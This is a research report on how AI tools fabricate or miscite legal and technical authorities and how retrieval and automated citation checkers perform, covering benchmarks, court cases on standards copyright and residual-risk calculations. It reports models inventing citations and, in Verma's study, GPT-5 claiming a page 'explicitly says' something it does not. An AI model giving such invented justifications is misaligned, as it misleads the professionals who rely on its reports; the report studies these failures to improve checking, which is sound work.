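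Keeping past versions of rules multiplies the text a registry must hold. The Thai collection that Akarajaradwong and colleagues searched contains 394,943 dated versions of 106,041 sections, or nearly four per section.

American state law is harder to collect than federal law. Hariri and Ho report that states publish their codes with little standardisation, sometimes even within one state. Hariri and Ho took the text from Justia, a legal information company, and obtained statutes for all 50 states but regulations for only 45. Building codes are probably even harder to collect because they have local amendments.

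A reputable database can also contain invented text. When Judge Castel attached the fake *Varghese* decision to his ruling in *Mata v. Avianca*, Westlaw and Lexis copied in its full text and added links to its citations, some of which led to other fake cases. UNC Law Library recounts that the companies replaced the text with an image within days. They now put warnings on rulings that discuss invented citations. Both have also occasionally linked an invented case name to the real case with the same citation.

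A system that checks only whether an authority is mentioned somewhere can accept a fabricated one. For example, a web search for the invented words of Rule 12.37(5) may now lead to a genuine High Court judgment, because the judge quoted them. The system therefore has to find the rule itself in the official registry.

### What a standards catalogue can confirm

A standards body's catalogue lists each standard's number, title and edition. Checking a citation against the catalogue can expose an invented number and often a standard cited for the wrong subject. The catalogue can't confirm what a particular clause requires, because the text is usually behind a paywall. For example, software can fetch OSHA's hard-hat rule from the eCFR and find which editions of ANSI Z89.1 the rule accepts, but it can't check the text of Section 9.7 in any of them.

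Standards bodies have a financial reason to charge for access. ASTM gets about 70% of its revenue from selling its standards, and one subscription package contains more than 2,300 construction standards that building codes refer to. The case for free access is strong when a standard becomes compulsory, because people can then face penalties for breaking a rule they have to pay to read.

### Copyright in standards that have become law

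American courts have so far mostly sided with free publication of standards incorporated into law. ASTM and two other standards bodies sued Public.Resource.Org, a nonprofit that posts legal materials online. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the fair use doctrine, which permits some copying without the owner's consent, allowed the nonprofit to post 184 standards that laws had directly incorporated by reference.

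In April 2026 a second appeals court, the Third Circuit, reached a similar result for a business. UpCodes, a startup, had published ten ASTM standards on steel and aluminium without a licence. No law named these standards directly, but Philadelphia had adopted the International Building Code, which named them. The court treated this indirect incorporation the same way as direct incorporation (*American Society for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc*, 2026).

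The court weighed the four factors in US copyright law:

- Purpose: ASTM publishes standards to describe current best practice, while UpCodes publishes them to show what the law requires. The judges held that this difference favoured UpCodes even though it had copied the text word for word.
- Nature of the work: standards are factual, and incorporation moves them even further from what copyright mainly protects.
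- Amount: UpCodes copied everything, including explanatory notes, but the building code incorporated the standards in full.
- Market harm: free copies can replace paid ones, but ASTM had already updated nine of the ten standards, and nobody had shown how much it earned from incorporated versions. The court found this factor "equivocal".

The Copyright Alliance's *ASTM v. UpCodes is a Troubling Misapplication of Warhol's Transformative Use Clarifications* objects that the court confused UpCodes's stated mission with the purpose of its copying. The judges anticipated this objection and said they relied on what UpCodes does, such as showing only versions that have become law, under the heading of the code that incorporates them. That answers part of the objection, but an engineer may read UpCodes's copy or ASTM's for the same reason, and the court acknowledged some overlap.

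The ruling is preliminary. The court refused to order UpCodes to take the standards down while the case continues. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026) records the court's view that "many important questions remain unanswered" about market harm. According to LawSites' *Third Circuit Rules That UpCodes' Publication of Incorporated Building Standards Is Likely* (2026), the judges also recognised that copying could undermine the development of new standards if it seriously hurt ASTM's finances.

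The leading European case concerns harmonised standards, which manufacturers can follow so that their products are presumed to meet EU law. Public.Resource.Org and an Irish group, Right to Know, challenged the European Commission's refusal to release four of these standards, in a case listed in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-588/21 P / Judgment* (2024). On 5 March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice annulled the refusal because an overriding public interest required disclosure.

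Readers disagree about how far the ruling goes. Kanevskaia, in *Is It Really All About the Money*, understands it to require free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. CEN and CENELEC, two of the bodies that write the standards, emphasise in *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) that the court left copyright intact. Verfassungsblog's *The Fall of The Great Paywall for EU Harmonised Standards* (2024) calls the ruling's reach "somewhat ambiguous" but argues that it obliges the EU to publish the standards without waiting for a request. The narrow reading fits the order, which concerned a request for four documents. A duty to publish would help retrieval more, because software needs the whole collection rather than documents released one at a time.

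None of these rulings settles whether a company may load incorporated standards into an AI system and display clauses in its answers. UpCodes sells AI tools to subscribers, but the appeal was about the free copies. Another Third Circuit ruling suggests AI companies should be cautious. According to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *Third Circuit affirms copyright in Westlaw headnotes and rejects fair use defense*, the court held that copyright protects Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries its editors write for court decisions. Headnotes explain the law but are not part of it, so the two decisions are consistent.

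The rulings also don't cover standards that no law has incorporated, even though a project specification may make them binding by contract. A retrieval system needs a licence for those, and a firm's subscription may not allow the firm to copy the text into an AI program. UpCodes keeps the edition that became law, which is right for checking code compliance but may be wrong for a specification that calls for the newest edition.

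### Errors that remain after search

Retrieval prevents nonexistent citations better than it prevents misattributions, because a system can fetch a genuine decision and still cite it for something it does not support. Demir reports in *Commit or Abstain* (2026) that 933 of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's database by mid-October involved a real authority miscited in this way.

The best-known test of commercial legal research tools, published by Magesh and colleagues in 2025, covered tools from 2024 and is now mainly of historical interest. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, although all of them used retrieval and vendors had marketed some as hallucination-free. These figures include answers that cited real sources for claims those sources did not support, so they do not measure how often the tools invented cases.

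Vendors have since changed their models, and no independent test of similar scope appears to have measured the current products. Individual failures continue. Demir mentions a New York federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote several filings admitted taking propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them.

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, reused many of Magesh's questions to test general-purpose models, some with web search. The researchers told the models to cite sources and had another model ask two follow-up questions in each conversation, one at a time. They then sampled up to five claims per answer and had GPT-5-mini look up the sources. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source was wrong or did not support it.

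| Model | Legal claims that failed | Research claims with a wrong source | Research claims the source did not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 33.5% | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 35.6% | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33.0% | 7.0% | 29.5% |

On legal questions, search helped Opus but not GPT-5.2, whose small increase is probably due to chance. In the research columns, search removed most of the wrong sources but left many claims that the sources did not support, which suggests why search may not be enough. Fan and colleagues did not publish the same breakdown for law. They suspect models struggled with research papers because the models could not open PDFs from search results. This could also be a problem for technical standards.

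These models are about a year old, and the search covered the open web, where a model may find commentary before it finds the official text. The automated judge also adds uncertainty. It agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, but that check covered only ten answers, all to research questions.

The follow-up questions also provide evidence that a fabricated reference can become context for later answers. Error rates on legal questions rose as conversations went on, and 3% to 20% of the wrong references in first answers reappeared later. This pattern would be expected if models drew on their earlier fabrications, although some may have repeated a reference because the same prompt would have produced it anyway.

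Hariri and Ho's LaborBench shows how a system can find the right rule and then cite another. Lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months preparing a comparison of the states' unemployment insurance laws. Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 edition into questions, such as whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from the federal statute, and tested five models from 2024 on them. On the yes/no questions, where guessing would get about half right, retrieval raised average accuracy from 53.6% to 65.6%.

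The department had not released its citations, so the researchers checked 30 answers by hand. For 93% of the answers, the right section was among the five that the search returned, but the model cited it in only 73%. In about six of the 30 answers, the model was given the right section but cited a different one or none. Even when the citation was right, the answer was right only 79% of the time.

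Gemini 1.5 Flash reported a difference between Colorado and federal law that does not exist. Both laws ask whether an employer had a worker on 20 days, each in a different week. The model correctly gave Colorado's threshold as 20 days but gave the federal one as 20 weeks.

The sample of 30 is too small to give precise rates, and newer models would probably choose better. But the gap between 93% and 73% is useful to anyone buying a retrieval tool, because a vendor that reports only how often its search finds the right section leaves out errors made after the search.

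### The right section in the wrong version

Akarajaradwong and colleagues measured how often law changes after a court applies it. Of 156,650 Thai decisions, 50.7% cite at least one provision that the legislature has since amended or repealed. The figure is 67.1% for the Supreme Court, partly because its decisions go back to 1935. Even among decisions from the 2010s, half cited a section that changed within five years.

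In one case, a woman died without a spouse, children or parents, and her sister claimed a lump sum from the social security fund. The text in force in 2014 did not allow siblings to inherit the money, but a 2015 amendment added them. When a model was given the current text, it incorrectly awarded the sister the money. With the older text, the same model produced the same result as the court.

To measure the effect, the researchers gave 13 open-weight models the sections that the court relied on, using either the text in force on the decision date or the current text. They graded the answers on the 0-to-10 scale that Thai bar examiners use. The current text lowered the average score by 0.25 points if a section had changed and by 0.79 if it was no longer in force.

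Amendments that changed the rule lowered scores by 0.45 points on average, while most that only tidied the wording did not lower them. Even a very small amendment could change the rule. In the Bankruptcy Act, for example, an amendment replaced "the two preceding sections" with "Section 115", which removed buyers' protection under section 114.

Checking section numbers would miss nearly all of this. With the current text of a changed rule, the models' citations matched the court's almost as well as before, but their answers were worse. Legal benchmarks have the same weakness. Akarajaradwong and colleagues reviewed 53 of them and found that 44 included statutes in the expected answers, but none graded whether a model had used the right version.

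Searching the law in force recovered only 0.11 points of the loss on amended sections and 0.47 points on repealed ones. The search itself limited the recovery, because it found the court's sections 40% of the time in an index of current law and 48% of the time in an index of the law on the decision date.

### Whether models use the search tool

A model given a search tool may not use it. On the Thai leaderboard, 27 of 33 models scored 0.21 to 2.60 points higher with a tool that searched the law in force than from memory. The other six scored slightly lower. Four of them never used the tool, one used it on about a third of the cases, and one searched regularly but did not benefit from what it found.

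| Model | Score from memory | Score with search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 7.40 | 7.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.90 | 7.28 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.79 | 6.39 |
| Pathumma 8B Think | 1.71 | 1.46 |

Search also nearly eliminated invented citations among the models that used it well. GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal invented 11.1% of its citations from memory, but its rate fell to about zero with search, as did the rates of the other proprietary models and both DeepSeek models. Some models that rarely or never searched still invented around a fifth of the sections they cited.

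This is the strongest evidence that retrieval helps prevent fabricated statutes, but it applies to a complete, dated collection of one country's legislation, which few professionals have in a form that software can search. Among the models that used the tool, the number of searches ranged from about one to 45 per case and was unrelated to rank.

Fable 5.1 scored higher from memory than any open-weight model did with search. But even a strong model's answer from memory comes with no official text for a reviewer to check it against, so search is more useful to someone who has to sign the work than the gain of 0.38 points suggests.

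### When the needed authority is missing

A search can also fail because the authority is not in the collection or does not exist, and the safe response is to say so. Demir tested this with 5,314 questions from CaseHOLD, a dataset built from excerpts of US court opinions. In each excerpt, the court cites a case, and the model has to pick which of five holdings (statements of what a case decided) the court attributed to that case. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", to every question and replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of them with a similar one from another case.

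| Model | Picked a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a right one was there |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 2.1% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81.1% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67.1% | 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Jev 1.14 | 30.1% | 26.2% |

TypeSafe's Jev is a "decision model", which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. It was the most cautious of the ten models Demir tested, but it rejected about a quarter of the questions that had a right answer. In the Korean fire-code test, most models answered about half of the questions for which they lacked a necessary provision.

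The rates may not carry over to the best current models. Demir used mostly small, cheap models and set their reasoning to the lowest level above none. The wrong holdings were also deliberately similar to the missing one. On the other hand, every question listed "none of these" as a choice, which lawyers seldom do when they prompt a research tool.

Requiring two models to agree reduced the errors. Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4% of the questions used for this comparison. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model from Perplexity picked the same one, the figure fell to 9.4%. However, the share of questions sent to a person even though the right holding was available rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. Stricter settings cut wrong citations to about 2% or less, but for most pairs of models they sent more than half of the questions to a person.

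A system can also wrongly conclude that no rule exists. In LaborBench, the instructions encouraged models to answer "no" if none of the five retrieved sections seemed relevant. When the models found nothing relevant, they answered correctly in only 12% of the cases where the right answer was "yes". An empty result may mean that the search failed, so a tool should report which collection it searched and for what date.

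It is easier to show that a rule number doesn't exist than to show that no rule grants a particular power. If a complete registry has no Rule 12.99, software can report that without relying on a model's judgment. But the court asked Pinsent Masons whether any rule empowered the court to release a liquidator, and no single lookup can answer that. A search would have returned several real provisions about release, and someone would still have had to read them and accept that none contained an express power.

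## How automated citation checkers work and how accurate they are

An automated citation checker fetches the official text and compares it with a finished document, so a reviewer can run one on any draft, whether a person or a model wrote it. Retrieval grounding instead fetches the text before a model writes. A checker's accuracy depends heavily on the type of error, and most of the evidence comes from American court decisions.

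### The stages of a check

A full check has six stages.

| Stage | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Which words are the citation, the quotation and the claim? | Pattern matching for the citation, usually a model for the rest |
| Resolve the identifier | Does the authority exist? | Exact lookup |
| Compare name and version | Do the name and date fit the identifier? | Exact for dates, approximate for names |
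| Open the pinpoint | Does the page or paragraph exist? | Exact, if the source keeps the official numbering |
| Match the quotation | Do the quoted words appear there? | Exact, after tidying the text |
| Judge support | Does the passage back up the claim? | A model's or a person's judgement |

The exact stages give the same answer every time, and a reviewer can repeat them by hand. A model's judgement offers neither advantage.

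Software can find a citation such as "653 F.3d 225" by its pattern, but matching each quotation to the right case is harder when a sentence cites several. When Liu and colleagues prepared their test material, they used a language model to extract each case name, quotation and proposition, but accepted only text that appeared word for word in the brief, so that the model could not add fabricated text.

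A mistake at this stage affects every later step. In *Cork v Smith*, Lawyer A removed the quotation marks from the invented rule before filing and left the words in italics. A checker that finds quotations by their quotation marks would have treated the passage as a paraphrase and skipped the exact comparison that would have exposed the invention.

Citation checkers need to tolerate some differences between case names. One brief in Liu and colleagues' material cites "FOP Lodge No. 89 v. Prince George's County", which CourtListener lists under "Fraternal Order of Police Lodge No. 89". A checker that required an exact match would flag this correct citation, but one that allowed too much variation might accept a different case with a similar name.

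Xu and colleagues met a similar problem with quotations from legislation when they built the quotation-checking software for their Canadian dataset. Models often joined a section's opening words to the one subparagraph that applied and left out everything in between. Lawyers do this too, but a plain word-for-word search would flag the result as fabricated. The software therefore looks first for identical text, then ignores spacing and formatting, then ignores punctuation and section notes, and finally splits the quotation and searches for each piece separately.

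When the retrained model had the statute in its prompt, 68.9% of its quotations matched the text word for word, ignoring spacing, and 80.2% matched under the looser rules. But the looser rules can also pass a misleading quotation, because joining separate pieces of the statute may change its meaning, for example if the missing words contain an exception.

### An outline for a statute

For legislation, the stages could run like this:

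```
for each citation in the document:
    law, section, paragraph, quotation, claim = extract(citation)  # patterns + model

    if law is not in the registry:                                 # exact
        if the registry is complete for this kind of law:
            report "no such law"
        else:
            report "not checked"
        go to the next citation

    if section is not in law:                                      # exact
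        report "no such section"; go to the next citation

    text = wording of section in force on work_date                # exact
    if text is empty:
        report "not in force on that date"; go to the next citation

    passage = paragraph of text                                    # exact
    if passage is empty:
        report "no such paragraph"; passage = text

    if there is a quotation:                                       # exact after tidying
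        if quotation is in passage:           report "words match"
        else if quotation is in text:         report "wrong paragraph"
        else if it is in another version:     report "wrong version"
        else:                                 report "words not found"

    verdict = model's view of whether passage supports claim       # judgement
    report verdict, with the official text beside the claim
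```

Citation checkers need a separate "not checked" result for citations whose source document is missing. If the software marks these citations as false, it will flag correct ones, and if it reports nothing, the reader will assume they passed.

If this program checked the draft of the insolvency letter that still had its quotation marks, it would find Rule 12.37 and paragraph (5), then report "words not found" before reaching the step that relies on the model's judgement.

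The last stage may need more text than the cited paragraph, because a provision can depend on a definition elsewhere, as in the Korean fire rules.

### Precision, recall and F1

Suppose a brief contains 20 false citations, and a checker issues 40 warnings, of which 16 are right. Its recall, the share of real errors that it finds, is 16 out of 20, or 80%. Its precision, the share of its warnings that are real errors, is 16 out of 40, or 40%. Researchers often combine the two in a single score:

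F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Here F1 is about 53%. The formula pulls the score towards the lower of the two figures, so a checker can't score well just by flagging everything. It also gives missed errors and false warnings equal weight, though few people who sign documents would consider them equally important.

### LePhantomCite

LePhantomCite, which Liu and colleagues released in June 2026, tests checkers on citations to American cases. Its 1,300 excerpts contain 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false. A thousand of the excerpts come from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the researchers inserted errors into half of those. The other 300 are older model answers about case holdings, 258 of which were wrong. About 850 of the errors are therefore artificial, and the rest are mistakes that models made.

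Misrepresented content is the largest group, with 416 errors. There are 189 mismatched names, 177 wrong pinpoints, 167 misquotations and 158 non-existent citations.

The researchers tested the checkers on 390 of the excerpts. They ran five models as agents, which choose their own next action. Each agent could look up a citation in CourtListener, search the web, fetch an opinion and search within it. After each action, it updated a list of which items were correct, hallucinated or pending. It had at most 30 steps per excerpt. A sixth system, Anthropic's Claude Code, used its own software with the same limit and access to CourtListener and the web.

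| System | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall without tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% | 58.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | 65.0% | 40.0% | 31.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21.1% | 55.1% | 30.5% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.0% | 41.1% | 18.6% | 35.1% |

Search tools raised recall for all five models tested with and without them. For three of the models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the tools also lowered precision, so these models found more errors but a larger share of their warnings were wrong.

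GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code, the other leading system, but raised many more false warnings. The published percentages imply about 314 errors in the test excerpts. On that basis, GPT-5 found about 265 of them and raised nearly 400 false warnings, or roughly one per excerpt, while Claude Code found just under 200 and raised about 60 false warnings. A reviewer using GPT-5's report would spend most of the time checking correct citations, whereas Claude Code's report would leave much less to check but omit more than a third of the errors.

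This comparison doesn't show which model is better at the task, because the two ran in different software. Liu and colleagues also corrected the answer key after finding that some GPT-5 warnings initially counted as false had identified real typing errors in the old briefs. The correction was justified, but it may have raised GPT-5's precision slightly more than the others'. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, whose results could be quite different.

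Both precision figures would also fall on ordinary documents, since about a quarter of the citations in this test are false.

### Recall by type of error

| Type of error | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% | 83.9% | 58.1% |
| Mismatched name | 100% | 83.8% | 96.5% | 100% | 84.2% | 49.1% |
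| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 64.3% | 78.6% | 42.9% | 31.0% |
| Misrepresented content | 83.2% | 66.4% | 48.9% | 60.3% | 51.1% | 45.8% |
| Wrong pinpoint | 52.8% | 3.6% | 50.9% | 18.9% | 26.4% | 18.9% |

Except for wrong pinpoints, GPT-5 caught a smaller share of errors at each successive stage of a check, as one would expect. It caught every error that a lookup can expose, nearly every misquotation, and five in six of the claims that the cited case did not support.

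The perfect scores call for some caution because the test set seems to contain only about 31 non-existent citations, and a checker with a true recall of 90% could still catch them all by luck. The researchers also created these citations by naming law reports that don't exist, such as a fourth series of the *California Reporter*, whereas chatbots usually name a real series when they invent a citation. The fake *Varghese* decision, for example, had a genuine reference that led to another case. The test would class that as a mismatched name, and GPT-5 caught all of the mismatched names as well.

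Claude Code's reported recall of 3.6% on wrong pinpoints is consistent with its overall recall of 62.8%, though it looks like a misprint and its margin of error, 14 points either way, can't be right. Excluding wrong pinpoints, Claude Code would have found about three quarters of the errors and GPT-5 about 91%.

The misquotation scores are surprisingly low, given that software can check quotations exactly. The agents chose their own queries to search the opinions and were not required to run a fixed comparison of every quotation. A weaker model might not have searched the text at all. Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's actions were citation lookups and only 15% were searches of an opinion's text, compared with 37% for GPT-5.

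### Why the agents failed

CourtListener's gaps caused some of the false warnings. The test excerpts include 132 correct citations that return no result there, many because they use Westlaw or Lexis numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of the 132 as hallucinated, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14.

GPT-5 confirmed another 40 of these citations through other sources and left 33 undecided. In one excerpt, it could not find *Walters v. Benedict College* under its Westlaw number, so it searched the web, found a federal court document that cited the case with the same number, and correctly accepted the citation. This method is risky because court documents now also quote many fabricated citations.

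Claude Code often searched for the opinion instead of its number. This avoids many false warnings, but it confirms only that the case exists, not that the number is correct.

Missing cases seem to explain only a small share of the false warnings, although Liu and colleagues emphasise them. GPT-5's 33 wrong flags are less than a tenth of its estimated false warnings, even if some missing cases produced more than one warning. The researchers reviewed false warnings only for non-existent citations, mismatched names and misquotations, so many of the others probably concerned pinpoint references or whether a source supported the claim, where there is more room for judgement.

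The step limit caused many of the missed errors. GPT-5 used all 30 steps on 29.5% of the excerpts, and 36.7% of its misses were citations it had not finished checking when the steps ran out. Repeated searches wasted some of those steps. In 39.7% of excerpts, it looked up the same citation more than once, often because it had found nothing the first time and searched again instead of drawing a conclusion. In 8.2%, it used slightly different terms to search for words it had already found, and sometimes began treating a correct quotation as suspect when the second search failed.

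Another 30.6% of the misses happened because GPT-5 didn't follow the task properly. It stopped before checking everything on its list, overlooked part of the text attached to a citation, or answered in a format that the scoring software couldn't read. Ordinary software could prevent most of these lapses by tracking the list and continuing the check until every item has a result.

GPT-5 averaged 15.3 steps per excerpt, although the median excerpt contains only two citations. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations.

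Missing page numbers cause a different kind of failure, which more steps would not fix. Of the opinions that the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. For a citation to pages 608–609 of *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, GPT-5 found both quoted phrases in CourtListener's copy but could not determine their page numbers. It searched for other copies, found some with partial page references, and left the page citation undecided after 28 steps. That was appropriate given the copies it found, but a lawyer with a Westlaw subscription could have settled the question almost immediately.

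### The right case at the wrong page

LePhantomCite tests the whole process, so a low score on pinpoint citations could mean that the agent never obtained the page or that it misread the page. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) separates the two by giving the model the text. Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the cited page, or the full decision if the citation gave no page. The model then had to judge whether that text supported the claim.

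Verma, a researcher at Bloomberg, took about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs and altered some of them in three ways. The easiest change to detect replaced the citation with one to an unrelated case. A harder one substituted another case from the same document, and the hardest kept the case and changed only the page. The results below are for five of the 14 model configurations, on court opinions. The stricter prompt told the model to look for any quoted words on the page and not to accept a page merely because it covers the same topic.

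| Model | Unrelated case caught | Case from same document caught | Wrong page caught | Wrong page caught, stricter prompt | Good citations flagged | Good citations flagged, stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.8% | 91.6% | 60.6% | 77.5% | 34.9% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 99.8% | 90.3% | 59.8% | 73.2% | 13.1% | 19.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 88.5% | 56.3% | 67.7% | 11.0% | 13.7% |
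| GPT-5 | 99.6% | 87.5% | 55.5% | 68.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.2% | 81.2% | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

Even when given the page, the models accepted between about 40% and 63% of the wrong pages under the ordinary prompt. They did better on briefs, where the best model caught 82.7% of the wrong pages. Verma suggests that briefs make narrower claims, so a wrong page is easier to notice, but did not test this.

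One example shows how the models go wrong. An opinion quotes a fraud case about Donald Trump's casinos for the point that "statements must be analyzed in context". Verma changed the cited page from 364, which is correct, to page 371, which describes competition among hotels in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" a court must consider a misrepresentation in its context, although no such words appear there.

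In about two thirds of GPT-5's mistakes on wrong pages, the explanation claimed that the page expressly stated something it did not. A reviewer who reads only the explanation would be reassured by an invented quotation.

Most of the altered citations came with a quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words appeared nowhere on the cited page. A simple text search would have found nearly all of these errors, which is a strong argument for running one first and using the model only for the remaining checks. However, the search depends on having the right page, and free copies of decisions often don't mark the pages.

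The stricter prompt helped every model, but it also made every model reject more good citations. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 36.4% of good citations, up from 11.9%. Claude Opus 4.6 changed least, though it still missed almost half of the wrong pages. Newer or larger models were not reliably better. For example, GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning caught fewer wrong pages than GPT-5.

The answer key is imperfect because a neighbouring page may support the same claim. Three legal analysts who labelled a small sample agreed with the key 88% of the time on opinions and 84% on briefs. Some of the models' apparent misses may therefore be correct answers, but probably not enough to explain a 40-point gap.

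### Checking from memory

Some people ask a chatbot whether a citation is right instead of looking it up. Chen and colleagues tested this in *LegalCiteBench* with two verification tasks, both without search. In the first, 21 models had to find and correct wrong volume numbers, page numbers or names of law reports in a paragraph of legal analysis. Sixteen scored between 41 and 48 out of 100. SaulLM-54B, a model with extra training on legal text, scored highest, at 75.59.

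In the second task, the model had to say whether a cited case was the right one for a described dispute and, if not, name the correct case. Scores ranged from 67.04 to 96.07, and Chen and colleagues conclude that checking citations is easier for models than producing them.

The ranking in the second task makes that conclusion doubtful. Mistral-7B, a small and fairly old model, came first. A version of DeepSeek-R1 with only 1.5 billion parameters scored 90.81, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 70.37. Very small models are unlikely to know more case law than large ones, so the score may partly reflect a habit, such as rejecting whatever case the question names. GPT-4o-mini, which graded the answers, came last on this task. The results are weak evidence for using a chatbot's memory to check citations.

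### Automatic judges compared with lawyers

Checking whether a model correctly judges a source's support for a claim requires human reviewers, and few studies have used them. *GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one copy of a model drafts a legal answer and another checks each claim against the passage it cites. The second copy sees the question, the passages and the draft, but not the reasoning behind the draft, so it can't simply agree with that reasoning. Two annotators with legal training reviewed 148 claims without seeing the checker's verdicts. Measured against their judgments, the checker flagged poorly supported claims with 80% precision and 88% recall.

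These figures are better than most of those above, probably because the task was easier. The checker already had the passages, and many of them were short extracts, such as clauses from contracts. But it was reliable only at separating supported claims from the rest. Its finer labels, for partial support, no support and a citation to the wrong passage, agreed only weakly with the annotators'.

Qian and colleagues also tried using the checker's verdicts to decide whether an answer had to be rewritten. The share of answers that were correct and had traceable citations fell from 70.8% to 48.1%, because the checker flagged almost every answer for changes and rewriting made the answers worse. In the final design, an exact test decides whether an answer goes out, partly by confirming that each citation leads to a passage the search returned, and the reader gets the model's verdicts as advice. This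 division of work seems sensible for a professional tool too.

The best evidence on legislation comes from the Colombian study, in which an automatic judge and a legal team agreed 91% of the time about wrong or invented citations. Manrique and colleagues also report a score of 0.88 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that discounts agreement by chance, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In that sample the judge never flagged an answer whose citations were good, so its precision was 100%. It missed errors in 9% of all the answers, so its accuracy was 91%. The researchers don't report recall, which could be much lower. If 90% of the answers contained a bad citation, recall was about 90%, but if only 20% did, it was about 55%.

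The same model judge was more lenient than the lawyers about citations but stricter about the quality of the answers. It rated the answers about half a point lower than the lawyers did on a five-point scale, and considered 8.8% of them useful to a practising lawyer, whereas the lawyers considered 41.8% useful.

For every question, the judge could compare the answer with one that an expert had written. An ordinary checker reviewing a new memo would have no such reference answer and would have to work from the legislation alone.

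### How much applies to statutes and standards

The main accuracy figures all concern case law. Liu et al. and Chen et al. used only citations to court decisions, and Verma deliberately left out statutes and regulations. The Colombian judge covered legislation but worked with expert answers. Xu et al. filtered their data with software that compares quotations with statutes, but they did not measure how often it was wrong. None of these tests includes technical standards.

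Some results should be better for legislation, because missing page numbers would not matter and a checker can use a complete official registry to determine whether a provision exists.

Checkers could be less accurate at tasks these tests don't cover. Court decisions rarely change after publication, so the tests don't measure whether a checker picks the right version of a rule. The misquotations in LePhantomCite substitute synonyms, so they don't test changes of meaning such as "may" for "shall". An exact comparison catches both kinds of error equally well, but a model that looks for similar meaning might accept either. Without the licensed text of a standard, a checker can verify only its number, title and edition.

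### Checkers on sale and in the courts

Several products already automate part of citation checking. CourtListener, for example, has a free lookup tool that extracts case citations from a text and reports whether CourtListener has a matching decision. The tool doesn't extract pinpoint citations, and CourtListener has no information on whether later courts have overruled a case.

Charlotin, who also runs the database, built PelAIkan, a tool that checks the references in a document and flags doubtful ones. What it caught in the Kansas filing shows that such a tool can help a judge, but its recall is unknown because nobody has reported how many errors it missed there or elsewhere.

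The large legal publishers sell similar tools to their subscribers. Thomson Reuters has Quick Check in Westlaw, with a version for judges, and LexisNexis has Brief Analysis. Both compare the quotations in an uploaded brief with the publisher's text and warn about cases that later courts have criticised or overruled. They should have an advantage in checking pinpoint citations, because these publishers have the page numbers that free collections lack.

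The size of that advantage is unknown. None of these providers appears to have published precision and recall figures from a test that outsiders could repeat. Liu and colleagues suggest that public agencies use LePhantomCite to test such tools before buying them. A court could do this with a few hundred excerpts, but the test would not show how well the tools check citations to statutes.

Henderson (2026) reports in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* that the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, now requires human review of every filing that uses AI. A lawyer there could still run an automated checker first, but the checker's report would not replace the human review.

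## Whether a licensed professional can rely on an automated check

A licensed professional can be sanctioned for a single false citation in a document they sign, so they need to know how likely the document is to still contain one after an automated check. A checker's recall does not directly measure this likelihood because it is an average over many citations.

### The risk left in one document

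Suppose a document has n citations, each with probability p of being fabricated, and the checker's recall is r. The chance that any one citation is a fabrication that the checker misses is p(1 − r). If errors are independent, the chance that at least one fabrication survives is:

1 − (1 − p(1 − r))ⁿ

Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 hallucinated 6.57% of the cases it cited, and that GPT-5 with search tools found 84.4% of the errors in LePhantomCite. At these rates, each citation has about a 1% chance (0.0657 × 0.156) of being a fabrication that the check misses, and a brief with 40 citations has about a 34% chance of containing at least one.

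| Fabrication rate | Recall | Basis for the recall figure | Chance that a fabrication survives in 40 citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.57% | 0% | No check | 93% |
| 6.57% | 84.4% | GPT-5, all five error types | 34% |
| 6.57% | 100% | GPT-5, non-existent citations only | 0% |
| 6.57% | 90% | A lower recall that could still produce that perfect score | 23% |
| 1.23% | 84.4% | GPT-5, with the best GPT-4o model as drafter | 7% |

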